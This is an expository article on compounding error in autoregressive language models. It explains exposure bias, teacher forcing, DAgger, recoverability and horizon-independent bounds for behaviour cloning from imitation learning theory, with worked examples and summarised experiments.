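# Compounding error in autoregressive models and what imitation learning theory says about recovery

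## How a language model comes to depend on its own earlier output

A language model is a program that reads text, called the *prefix*, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. To produce an answer, the software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the prefix and runs the model again on the result. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end. Researchers call a model that works this way *autoregressive*.

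A language model's output becomes part of its input, so a wrong token near the start of an answer is part of the input for every later token. One mistake may therefore lead to others, making total error grow faster with length than it would if the mistakes were independent. This growth is called *compounding error*. Much of the theory comes from imitation learning, the study of learners that copy an expert's decisions. Researchers in that field encountered the problem in self-driving cars that slowly drifted off the road.

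Working one token at a time is no handicap in itself. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the ones before it:

P(r₁, r₂, …, r_H) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × … × P(r_H | r₁, …, r_{H−1})

Here H, the *horizon*, is the number of tokens. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) conclude in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that for any distribution over sequences, some next-token predictor reproduces it exactly, however much planning went into the text. Problems arise when predictors are slightly wrong, and they depend on which prefixes the predictors were trained on.

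### Training on someone else's prefixes

In ordinary training, a language model learns from text it did not generate. At each position it receives the true preceding tokens and must give a high probability to the true next one. If it favours "run" where the text has "walk", the training procedure penalises the error and continues from "walk". This method is called *teacher forcing*, a term that goes back to Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is efficient because a transformer (the usual architecture of language models) can process a whole known sequence at once. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) still describes it as the implicit standard.

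In training, the model sees only prefixes from the data, but when it writes for a user, it must continue its own output. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch *exposure bias* in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. It is the form that *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a learner saw in training and those it reaches when it acts, takes in text generation.

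Teacher forcing can also fail for a reason unrelated to exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped graph to a named goal. Once the model is given the first node of the route during training, it can read each later node off the list of edges, so it learns to do that instead of learning which branch to take. It then fails at the first real choice, even on problems like those it was trained on. Arguments about compounding error don't cover this failure, because they depend on the model being a good predictor to begin with.

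### Text generation as imitation learning

In imitation learning terms, the prefix is the *state*, the next token is the *action*, and the language model is the *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The *expert* is the person or stronger model that wrote the reference text. Each action changes the state by adding a token to the end of the prefix. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, used this mapping to show that teacher forcing is the same procedure as *behaviour cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which the learner fits an expert's recorded decisions and never acts during training.

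In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) use a formal version in which the state contains the entire history. Because a mistake stays in that history, a text that repairs one never again has the same prefix as a text without it, whereas a car that drifts can steer back to exactly where a car that never drifted would be.

The theory also requires a *reward*, a score for how well the model did. The reward can apply to the whole answer (is the final number right?) or to each step. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, handle both cases by capping the total reward at R. If the whole answer earns a single point, R is 1, and an early mistake can lose at most that point. When every step can earn a point, R is H, the number of steps, and an early mistake can lose nearly all of them. The classical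 worst case, in which error grows with the square of the length, assumes this per-step reward.

### Log loss and KL divergence

Suppose the prefix is "She went for a", and in the expert's text the next word is "walk" 80% of the time and "run" 20%. A model gives each word a probability of 0.5. *Log loss*, the usual training objective, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. Here it is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, whichever word appears. If the model had given "run" a probability of only 0.01, the loss when "run" appeared would be about 4.6, so log loss and training penalize confident mistakes heavily.

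*KL divergence* compares the two distributions directly, weighting by the expert's probabilities:

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.19

The KL divergence is zero when the model matches the expert. The average log loss of 0.69 is the divergence of 0.19 plus 0.50 that no model could avoid, because the text itself varies. Since the unavoidable part is constant, lowering the log loss also lowers the divergence. KL divergence is not symmetric, so weighting by the model's probabilities instead of the expert's gives a different value, 0.22. The two directions can differ much more when the distributions are less even.

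Human text shows only the token the writer chose at each position. A teacher model gives probabilities for every possible next token, and it can do this for any prefix, including one that no person wrote. *PA1-OPD* (2026) uses this in pretraining, supervising the student both on prefixes from the corpus and on the same prefixes extended by one token that the student picked.

These measures can quantify exposure bias. Arora and colleagues had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, continue passages from Wikipedia, and compared its KL error on its own prefixes with its error on reference prefixes. When the model always took its most probable token, its total error was 61% higher than predicted from its per-step error on reference text, and when it sampled from its probabilities, the excess was 39%. These figures are approximate because the "expert" was another copy of GPT-2 with extra training on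 the same articles. Average log loss on held-out text does not capture any of this excess because it is computed only on reference prefixes.

An earlier paper, *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019), reported evidence to the contrary. It gave a transformer 100-word prefixes in shuffled order, and the model still wrote fairly good text. The two results are compatible, since prose can drift from what an expert would have written and still read well, though in arithmetic such drift is more likely to produce a wrong answer.

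### A slip carried forward, and a slip repaired

Apples cost $2 and oranges $3, and Sara buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. The right working is 8 + 6 = 14. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses this problem to illustrate how to plant an error:

> 4 apples × $2 = $8. 2 oranges × $3 = $5. Total = $8 + $5 = $13.

Two numbers in the output differ from those in the correct solution, but the model would have made only one mistake, because the 13 in the last line is the correct sum given the 5 already in the prefix.

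Now suppose the text continues differently after the slip:

> 4 apples × $2 = $8. 2 oranges × $3 = $5. Wait, 2 × 3 is 6, so the oranges cost $6. Total = $8 + $6 = $14.

The wrong 5 is still in the prefix, and the model cannot delete it. To recover, the model had to give enough probability to a word like "Wait" where an ordinary solution continues with "Total", and then add the 6 instead of the 5. A reward based on the final answer gives this solution full marks. When *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the reasoning of recent models, some continued from the error, while others, including Gemini 3 Flash, detected it and reached the right answer.

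### Four kinds of decline

A long answer can go wrong for at least four reasons, which discussions of compounding error often run together.

Mistakes can add up even when they are independent. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if the chance of a wrong token is 1% at every step, the chance of at least one in 200 tokens is above 86%. With an error rate of ε, the chance of a flawless answer of H tokens is (1 − ε)^H. Yann LeCun has argued along these lines that autoregressive models are doomed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions that the error rate is constant and that errors are never repaired, so any single error fails the task. The formula uses only the error rate on correct prefixes, so it describes an answer only up to the first mistake. The share of flawless answers falls with length in the same way whether later mistakes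 are rare or certain, so this decline is poor evidence for compounding.

One mistake can also ruin everything downstream while the model works as well as before. That is the $13 answer.

A mistake can also make the model more likely to err on later steps that it would otherwise have got right. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning* when the model's own earlier errors in the prefix cause it.

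Finally, long input can lower a model's accuracy even when it contains no mistakes. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave a model the facts x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. It answered 146. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, it restated the facts correctly and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that the value of x2 was missing. The effect varies between models. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on grade-school maths problems, while Gemini gained 6. The effect also seems to shrink with scale, since Sinha and colleagues found that very large models stayed almost perfect on their simple addition task after 100 turns of error-free history.

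A success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these. An experimenter has to look at individual steps late in a task, both when the history is correct and after an error. The experimenter also has to grade each step after an error twice, once against the reference solution and once on whether it follows correctly from the value the model is actually using.

| Cause of decline | Late steps, correct history | After an error, marked against the reference | After an error, marked from the model's own value |
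|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected mistakes | steady | steady | steady |
| One mistake ruins the rest | steady | near zero | steady |
| Mistakes breed mistakes | steady | lower | lower |
| Long input | falling | falling | falling, as with a correct history |

Real models combine the cases in the table's rows. Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested nearly all of these cases in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*. Their models had to make a chain of calls to small programs, choosing each program by whether the current number was odd or even and passing it that number. With a correct history, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, fell from 70% on single calls to 54% on chains of eight. With its own history, it fell from 70% to 17%. Length can account for the smaller drop, and the model's own errors account for the 37-point difference between the two results on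 chains of eight.

Noorain and colleagues tested models on a task in which each step called a program that transformed a number using constants hidden from the model. When they marked the outputs against the reference, none of the 869 steps taken after an error was correct, across all the models. None realistically could be, because a model that had left the reference path could not compute its way back without knowing the constants. They then re-marked the same outputs by whether each call followed correctly from the number the model held. By this measure, an earlier error cut accuracy by about 15% for Llama 3.1 8B and 32% for ALLaM 2 7B, relative to steps with no earlier error. Most of the apparent collapse therefore came from earlier errors putting the reference answers out of reach, and a smaller share came from earlier errors making new ones more likely. Both models are weak and the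 intervals are wide (2% to 27% for Llama), so the split is better taken as a demonstration of the method than as a general figure.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tried to separate the effects of step count and context length differently, by limiting how much context an agent could carry. Performance got worse, which the paper takes as evidence that agents degrade because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The inference is weak because limiting context can also remove information the agent needs.

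Three training methods are meant to prepare a model for prefixes that contain its own mistakes. *Scheduled sampling*, which Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) proposed, replaces a growing share of the reference tokens in the training prefix with tokens the model picked. *On-policy training* trains the model on sequences it wrote itself. In one version, the model is a student that learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities at each prefix in those sequences. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) sets out to improve this version. *Self-correction training* trains the model to find and repair errors in what it has already written.

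## The classical result: error growing with the square of length

Suppose a learner trained on an expert's recorded runs picks a different action from the expert once in a thousand steps on the states in those runs. If that rate held throughout a 100-step task and each mistake lost one point, the learner would lose 0.1 points per run on average. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the guarantee is much weaker than this, because the rate holds only on states the expert visits, and a mistake may take the learner to a state the expert doesn't visit.

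### Deriving the bound

Let the task have H steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and let ε be the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states in the expert's runs. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is in a state that the expert visits, where its error rate is known. The chance that the first mistake comes at a particular step is at most the error rate at that step. The chance that the learner ever leaves the expert's path is therefore at most the sum of these rates over all H steps, which is εH.

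The demonstrations contain no information about what the learner does after that. In the worst case it loses a point at every step, and a whole run has only H points to lose. So:

extra cost ≤ (chance of leaving the path) × (most a run can lose) ≤ εH × H = εH²

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, at most one run in ten leaves the path, and such a run loses at most 100 points. The average loss is therefore at most 10 points, 100 times the 0.1 points that would be lost if mistakes did not affect later steps.

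The learner would lose the full 10 points only if it made all its mistakes at the first step, when all 100 steps remain. A mistake at step 60 can spoil only the last 41 steps. If the mistakes are spread evenly, the bound falls to εH(H + 1)/2, or 5.05 points, which still grows with the square of the length. The table uses the simpler bound, again with ε = 0.001.

| Steps | Loss if each mistake costs one point | Worst-case loss | Worst case as a share of the task |
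|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100% |

At 1,000 steps the bound is as large as the whole task, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Two examples of quadratic growth

This upper bound is not needlessly pessimistic. *Behavioral Cloning* (Sokolov, 2018) gives an example with a start state, a good state and a bad state. The expert goes from the start to the good state and stays there. It would know what to do in the bad state but never visits it, so no demonstration shows the right action there.

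Suppose a learner makes the wrong move at the start 10% of the time, always acts correctly in the good state and always picks the wrong action in the bad one. On the expert's runs, it errs only at the first of the 100 steps, so its average error per step is 0.1/100 = 0.001. When it acts for itself, one run in ten goes to the bad state and loses all 100 points, so the average loss is 10, which is exactly εH². Training on demonstrations could easily produce this learner, because its error on the expert's runs is as low as the theorem requires.

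Sokolov's other example, which comes from Kääriäinen, is closer to text. A program gives each word in a sequence one of two labels, using the word and the label it gave the previous word. The correct label happens to be the same throughout, so the program does well in training by copying the previous label, and it slips with probability ε. When it runs on its own output, a wrong label persists until a second slip happens to reverse it. The expected number of wrong labels is

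H/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(H+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2

For ε = 0.001 this gives about 4.7 wrong labels in 100 and 17.7 in 200, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors. The growth slows for longer sequences, because the program can't get more than half the labels wrong on average.

Self-driving cars have shown similar behaviour. A driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a learner that receives its previous action as input learns to repeat it. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how such a car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking.

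### Recoverability

An expert placed in Sokolov's bad state would know the right action. The learner loses everything there only because it never saw that action. In other tasks, a wrong move does damage that even the expert could not undo. *Recoverability* measures this difference.

Let Q(s, a) be the expected cost, from now to the end of the task, of taking action a in state s and then letting the expert make every later decision. Then

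μ = the largest value of Q(s, a) − Q(s, expert's action), over all steps, states and actions

μ is the largest loss that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When μ is small, mistakes are easy to recover from. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) explains μ intuitively as the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake.

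Suppose the task is to write the numbers from 1 to 100, and each number in the right place earns a point. The learner writes 47 where 37 belongs. An expert who takes over then writes 38, 39 and so on, so the mistake loses only one point and μ is 1.

Now suppose that a program scores the same list but stops at the first wrong number, giving points only for the numbers before it. If the learner gets the first number wrong, it loses all 100 points, and nothing the expert writes afterwards can win any back, so μ equals H. Only the scoring has changed, which shows that recoverability doesn't depend on the expert alone, a point Swamy and colleagues also stress.

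Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, used this quantity to prove a second bound. It requires the learner's error rate on the states that the learner itself reaches, written here as ε_own:

extra cost ≤ μ × H × ε_own

The proof uses a mixed policy in which the learner picks the first k actions and the expert picks the rest. The expert picks every action when k = 0, and the learner picks every action when k = H. Increasing k by one changes who picks a single action. If the two would have picked the same action, the change adds nothing, and otherwise it adds at most μ. Each of the H changes therefore adds at most μ times the chance that they disagree at that step.

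If ε_own is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 points for the forgiving list, the same as for unconnected mistakes, and 10 points for the strict list. Swamy and colleagues prove that when μ is close to H, there are tasks where even a learner that can query an expert faces quadratic growth. For the loss on such a task to grow only in proportion to length, the learner's error rate per step must shrink as the task gets longer, so a task ten times as long requires a tenth of the error rate.

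### DAgger

The second bound is useful only if the learner has a low error rate on the states it reaches itself, and those states change whenever the learner changes. An early solution was to train a separate policy for each step. The first policy learns from the expert's opening moves, the second learns what the expert would do after the first policy has acted, and so on. Ross and colleagues considered this impractical for long tasks, because it needs H policies trained in sequence. Their alternative, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), trains one policy over several rounds:

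1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner performs the task, and its mistakes take full effect.
3. For every state the learner reached, the expert gives the action it would have taken there. The answer goes into the data but doesn't change what happened.
4. The learner trains again on all the data collected so far.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the experimenter keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

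In early rounds, the expert can also take control for some steps, so that a poor first policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach.

If the learner is a language model that has written "2 oranges × $3 = $5", an expert might give "Wait" as the next token. The mistake and the expert's token together become a training example of how to recover. Ordinary demonstrations contain such examples only if the expert made similar mistakes.

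Standard learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same fixed source. DAgger breaks this assumption because every new policy reaches new states. Ross and colleagues therefore used the theory of *online learning*, in which a learner makes a series of choices and discovers the loss of each only afterwards. In each round of DAgger, the choice is a policy, and the loss is how often that policy disagrees with the expert on the states the policy reaches.

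An online method has *no regret* if, over many rounds, its average loss comes arbitrarily close to that of the best single policy, or falls below it. The best single policy here is the one that would have done best on the pooled data from all the rounds. Training again on everything collected so far has this property when the loss function is strongly convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped with one lowest point. Call the best policy's error rate on the pooled data ε_pool. The average error of DAgger's policies, each on its own states, is then at most ε_pool plus a gap that shrinks with more rounds. Since the best of a set of policies can't be worse than their average, at least one of them has an error rate that low on its own states. Putting that rate into the second bound gives an extra cost of at most

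μ × H × ε_pool + a constant

after a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH.

The proof of this guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, so it doesn't cover neural networks. *An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) notes that formal results exist only for simpler learners, such as linear predictors, but that DAgger often works well with other learners too.

The other weak point is that ε_pool may be larger than the ε in the quadratic bound, because the pooled data includes all the odd situations that earlier policies got into. Bagnell describes the guarantee as meaning that either the prediction problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies does well. But with H = 100 and μ = 1, ε_pool would have to be 100 times ε before DAgger's bound was as bad as the quadratic one.

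### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues first tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. The learner was a linear function that turned a shrunken image of the screen into a steering angle. A human expert supplied the correct steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images.

When the learner trained only on laps that the human drove, more data did not help, because the laps were all much alike and showed little about how to get back from the edge. Bagnell puts the kart's falls at three to four per lap. With SMILe, an earlier interactive method that picks at random among several policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. With DAgger, it almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

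In the second test, the learner played Super Mario Bros. from image features. Its expert was a planning program that had access to the game's internal state and could simulate future moves exactly. The planner always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its demonstrations never showed Mario pressed up against one. A learner trained on them often got stuck against obstacles, and more demonstrations didn't help. DAgger's learner also got stuck in early rounds, but the planner then labelled those states and the learner learned to get free. It travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 long. The average rose to 3,030 when the planner took control for part of the early rounds, perhaps because this freed Mario and produced more varied data.

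The third test was the closest to text generation. A linear classifier identified the letters of handwritten words in order, using the image of each letter and its own prediction for the previous one. The dataset contained about 6,600 words.

| Training method | Letters correct |
|---|---|
| Each letter on its own | 82% |
| With the previous letter, always correct in training | 83.6% |
| With the previous letter, trained by DAgger | 85.5% |

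The middle row is teacher forcing. DAgger removed about 12% of its remaining errors, a much smaller gain than in the racing game. Ross and colleagues point out that earlier predictions made up only a small part of the classifier's input. After a wrong guess, the classifier could still use the image of the next letter to identify it. A language model halfway through a calculation may have no such help if its own output is the only record of an intermediate result.

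All three learners were linear, so the tests show what happens to simple models that can't copy the expert exactly and are weaker evidence about large networks. Spencer and colleagues found that plain training on demonstrations did very well on the imitation learning benchmarks common at the time, once the model was flexible enough to represent the expert.

### Conditions on the expert and the task

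DAgger needs an expert who can answer in any state the learner reaches. This is often impractical for a human driver, who would have to give steering commands at full speed that had no effect on the car. Getting these answers is easier for text, because software can stop at any prefix and wait.

The expert must also know how to continue after a mistake. To continue correctly from "2 oranges × $3 = $5", the expert has to notice that the 5 is wrong. If the expert just adds 8 and 5, the learner gets a training example of carrying a mistake forward. The definition of μ already accounts for this, because μ is measured with the same expert completing the rest of the task. If that expert is bad at repairing mistakes, μ is large, even when someone else could have recovered easily.

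Finally, recovery has to be possible. If a wrong action does permanent damage, expert advice about later steps can't undo it, so the learner has to avoid the action.

The learner may not need an expert it can query if the demonstrations already contain enough recoveries. Spencer and colleagues consider a learner that visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does. Trained on demonstrations alone, it does at most CμHε worse than the expert. With C = 5, μ = 1 and the usual values of H and ε, that is 0.5 points instead of 10. This bound is hard to rely on for text, because the state is the whole prefix. If a model makes a mistake that no human writer would make, the resulting prefix never occurs in human text, so no finite C exists.

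### Weighing mistakes by their cost

DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, illustrate the danger with a car driving near a cliff. Once the car goes over the edge, the expert steers straight ahead, which is very easy to imitate. A learner that only counts disagreements could therefore score well by driving off the cliff at once. Their algorithm, AggreVaTe, trains on *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given point to the end. The learner drives until a random moment and tries some action, and then the expert finishes the run. The algorithm records the cost of the rest of the run and trains the learner to prefer actions after which that cost is low. A slight swerve that the expert can correct therefore has a much lower cost than an action that puts the car beyond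 rescue.

Learning from the expert's cost-to-go works badly when the expert is much more skilled than the learner can become. Suppose the expert can safely take a short, narrow road between two cliffs, but the learner can manage only a longer, safer one. The expert's cost-to-go is lower on the narrow road, so the algorithm sends the learner there, and it eventually falls. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also proves a more basic limit: a learner that can represent each step's reward but not the expert's long-run value can't always learn efficiently, even on two-step tasks where it can query the expert.

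### How far the quadratic bound applies to text

The classical bound contains H² because the model has H chances to make a mistake and each mistake can lose up to H points of reward. If the total reward is capped at R, as in the version that Foster and colleagues use, the same argument gives εHR. For a maths answer marked right or wrong, R is 1 and the bound is εH. With ε = 0.001, the chance of failure is at most 10% for a 100-token answer and 20% for a 200-token one. Because this bound grows linearly, a plot of final-answer accuracy against length can't show a quadratic loss, however badly each mistake affects later tokens.

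In the worst case, the share of the available reward at risk is εH under both kinds of scoring. When every step earns a point, the worst case for 100 steps is a loss of 10 points out of 100, which is also 10%. The two kinds of scoring differ more in the best case. With a point for each step and easy recovery, the share lost stays near ε however long the task is. With one mark for the whole answer, the loss stays that low only if the model repairs nearly every mistake that matters before it finishes.

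Some text tasks give credit throughout, such as a long translation marked sentence by sentence or an agent's list of separate jobs. The quadratic bound can apply to these, but usually with a smaller number in place of one of the two factors of H. Bagnell suggests reading H as an effective horizon, meaning how long the effects of a mistake can last. If the error rate ε is 0.001 per word and a mistranslated word affects at most the next 20 words, the loss over 1,000 words is around 0.001 × 1,000 × 20 = 20 points, far below the εH² bound of 1,000.

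Recoverability, μ, is a maximum over all possible actions, including the token that ends the answer. A model that picks this token before giving a result loses the whole mark, and no expert can add anything afterwards. So μ is 1 for almost any task with one final mark, the same as R, and the worst-case bound for DAgger has the same form as the bound for training on demonstrations.

The average loss per disagreement is more informative here than the maximum, μ. In the proof of the second bound, each disagreement adds the loss from that particular action, and μ is only an upper limit on that loss. Suppose a model disagrees with the expert on one token in 1,000 over a 1,000-token answer, and each disagreement lowers the expert's chance of finishing correctly by 5 percentage points on average. The model's expected loss is then 0.05 marks, although the worst-case bound is a full mark.

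Counting disagreements is a crude way to measure error in text. A person might continue "She went for a" with either "walk" or "run", so a model that picks "run" when the person picked "walk" hasn't made a mistake. The classical analysis works best when the expert has one right action in each state. Foster and colleagues instead use log loss to compare the model's probabilities with the expert's, which gives training on demonstrations a better guarantee.

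## When training on demonstrations alone avoids compounding error

The quadratic bound limits how much harm a given error rate can cause over H steps. Developers instead start with n demonstrations, and the learner's error rate depends on what it can learn from them. Foster and colleagues analysed the problem in terms of n and found conditions under which the guarantee for training on demonstrations doesn't get worse as H grows.

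The learner must minimise log loss, and the total reward for a run must lie between 0 and R. The expert must be deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state, and some policy available to the learner must reproduce the expert exactly. These conditions exclude noisy experts, which *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) studies, and models too limited to reproduce the expert.

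Let Π be the set of policies the learner can choose from and |Π| their number. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the demonstrations,

lost reward ≤ 8R × ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

The formula does not contain H. Suppose a learner chooses among a million policies using 10,000 demonstrations, each answer gets a single pass-or-fail mark, and δ is 0.05. The bound is then 0.014, so the learner fails at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the expert, whether the answers are 10 tokens long or 10,000. The older analysis gives a bound proportional to RH × ln(|Π|/δ)/n, which has an extra factor of H.

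A neural network has far too many possible settings to count this way, so Foster and colleagues replace |Π| with the number of policies needed to approximate all the others closely. Longer sequences require a closer approximation, so some dependence on H can return. This dependence is at most logarithmic for simple parametric models but can be a power of H for richer ones.

### From log loss to lost reward

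The proof first treats each demonstration as a single object. By the chain rule, the log losses on a sequence's tokens sum to the negative log probability of the whole sequence. The policy with the lowest log loss is therefore the maximum likelihood policy, the one that makes the n demonstrations most probable together.

The next step measures how far that policy's distribution over whole sequences lies from the expert's. The squared *Hellinger distance* between distributions P and Q is

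D² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))²

where the sum runs over all possible sequences y. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they have no sequence in common. In the earlier "walk" and "run" example, it is about 0.10. KL divergence has no upper limit, but D² can't exceed 2, however wrong the model is.

Take a policy at squared distance D² from the expert. For each demonstration, compute the square root of the policy's probability divided by the expert's. The average of this quantity over the expert's sequences is exactly 1 − D²/2, so for n independent demonstrations the average of the product is (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). The policy can match or beat the expert's likelihood only if the product reaches 1. A non-negative quantity with a small average rarely gets that high, and the chance here is at most e^(−nD²/2). With |Π| policies to choose from, the chance that any policy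 at least this far away wins is at most |Π| × e^(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ gives

D² ≤ 2 × ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The number of tokens never enters, because a whole sequence counts as one draw.

The last step is to convert distance into lost reward. Let ρ be the chance that the learner departs from the expert's actions at any point in a run. As in the classical derivation, the expected loss is at most Rρ, where R is the most a run can lose. Foster and colleagues show that ρ is at most 4D², which leads to the factor of 8 in the theorem. For text, suppose the expert always writes the same answer to a prompt and the model writes it with probability p. Then ρ is 1 − p and D² is 2 − 2√p, which is at least 1 − p.

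Training measures errors on the expert's runs, but the learner makes them on its own, which was the classical difficulty. This mismatch doesn't affect ρ, because expert and learner pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whichever of them is in control.

### Where the older analysis was loose

The older analysis also has two steps, first bounding the learner's average error rate per step by roughly ln|Π|/n and then multiplying by RH. Each step is tight on its own, but the two worst cases come from different learners.

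Over 1,000 runs of 100 steps, one learner might get every step wrong in just one run, while another makes one mistake in each of 100 runs. Both have an average error rate of 0.001 per step, but if any mistake ruins a run, the first fails in one run out of 1,000 and the second in one out of ten. The older analysis uses only the average error rate, so it has to allow for the second case. But a policy that departs from the expert in a tenth of all runs would also disagree with about a tenth of the demonstrations, and training would find a policy that fits them better.

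Sokolov's learner illustrates this. It makes the wrong first move 10% of the time and then loses everything. Every demonstration begins in the start state, where the learner gives the expert's move a probability of only 90%. After 100 demonstrations, the recorded actions are about 38,000 times less probable under the learner's policy than under the expert's.

The quadratic bound is still correct for a learner with a known error rate ε, but ε does not stay fixed as tasks get longer. If mistakes occur one per run and n is constant, the error rate that can remain after training falls in proportion to 1/H.

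Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound without log loss. It applies to a learner that minimises the number of wrong actions, provided the learner can choose only among deterministic policies and makes no errors on any demonstration.

### Shared parameters and random experts

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so longer text doesn't necessarily mean more to learn. A robot could instead have a separate controller for each step. With k options for each controller, there are k^H possible policies, so ln|Π| = H × ln k and the factor of H returns through the size of the policy class.

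The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. C is ln|Π|, and C₁ is the same quantity when the learner chooses a controller for only one step.

| Reward | Deterministic expert, shared parameters | Deterministic expert, separate parameters | Random expert, shared parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark per run | C/n | H × C₁/n | √(C/n) |
| One point per step | H × C/n | H² × C₁/n | H × √(C/n) |

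In the second row, H points are available. Dividing each entry in that row by H gives the entry above it, so with shared parameters the fraction of the reward lost doesn't grow with length under either kind of scoring.

The last column matters most for text, because people don't always continue a prefix in the same way. A random expert makes learning slower: halving the loss takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The full bound is roughly

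lost reward ≤ √(σ² × C/n) + R × C × ln(n)/n

Here σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward. It is the sum, over all steps, of the average squared change in expected reward caused by the action the expert happened to take. It never exceeds the variance of the expert's total reward. If an expert writer always reaches the right answer but varies the wording, σ² is zero and the faster rate applies again. If the writer is right 90% of the time, σ² is at most 0.09.

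When each step is worth a point, σ² can be as large as H², and the number of demonstrations needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points is then proportional to H². Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. The number needed falls to one proportional to H if no single action raises or lowers the expert's expected reward by more than a constant.

### What queries to the expert can add

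DAgger improved on training on demonstrations by replacing H² with μH in the error bound, where μ is small if mistakes are easy to recover from. But with a deterministic expert and shared parameters, demonstrations alone already give a bound proportional to H. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method, including one that can query the expert, can beat H/n by more than a constant factor on every problem, even when μ is 1.

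In a small example, a run starts in a rare state with probability 1/n and stays there for all H steps. Two candidate experts differ only in what they do in that state. About 37% of the time, none of n demonstration runs includes that state, so the learner has to guess what to do there. If it guesses wrong, it loses H points in one run out of n on average. Being able to query the expert doesn't help, because the learner can't choose to visit the rare state.

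This is a worst case over problems, and queries help on some of them. When each step has its own parameters, a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R with μ in the bound. Queries can also help when the expert's behaviour is hard to copy but its corrections are easy to learn. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task where the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern. A learner with only demonstrations has to learn that pattern, while DAgger can make a bad first move and learn the simple correction.

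The result also depends on how we measure the cost of data. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count labelled states instead of whole runs. Their version of DAgger asks the expert to label one state from each run and updates the policy immediately. If a queried label costs k times as much as a recorded one, this method has a better guarantee than training on demonstrations when k is well below R/μ. When each step is worth one point and recovery is easy, R/μ can be as high as H. When an answer gets only one final mark, R and μ are both 1, so this theorem guarantees no advantage from querying the expert.

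Li and Zhang tested the method on four simulated robot tasks of 1,000 steps each. With half as many labels, it matched or beat training on demonstrations in several of the tasks, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones.

### Experiments with longer tasks

To test their theory, Foster and colleagues trained or obtained neural network experts and recorded their runs. They then trained a new network of the same design on those runs, so the learner could in principle represent the expert. They varied the length of the task and scaled the rewards to keep the expert's total reward at about 1.

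In Walker2d, the learner controls the joints of a stick figure to make it walk to the right. Its loss relative to the expert hardly changed as runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, the loss fell slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer runs contain more examples, since n runs of H steps provide nH state-action pairs. Both tasks require much the same skill at step 400 as at step 40, which is the most favourable case for the theory.

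The theory also doesn't fully cover Walker2d, where the actions are continuous quantities (forces on joints). *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites earlier work showing that log loss can fail when the expert is deterministic and its actions are continuous. Text doesn't have this problem because the model chooses from a finite list of tokens.

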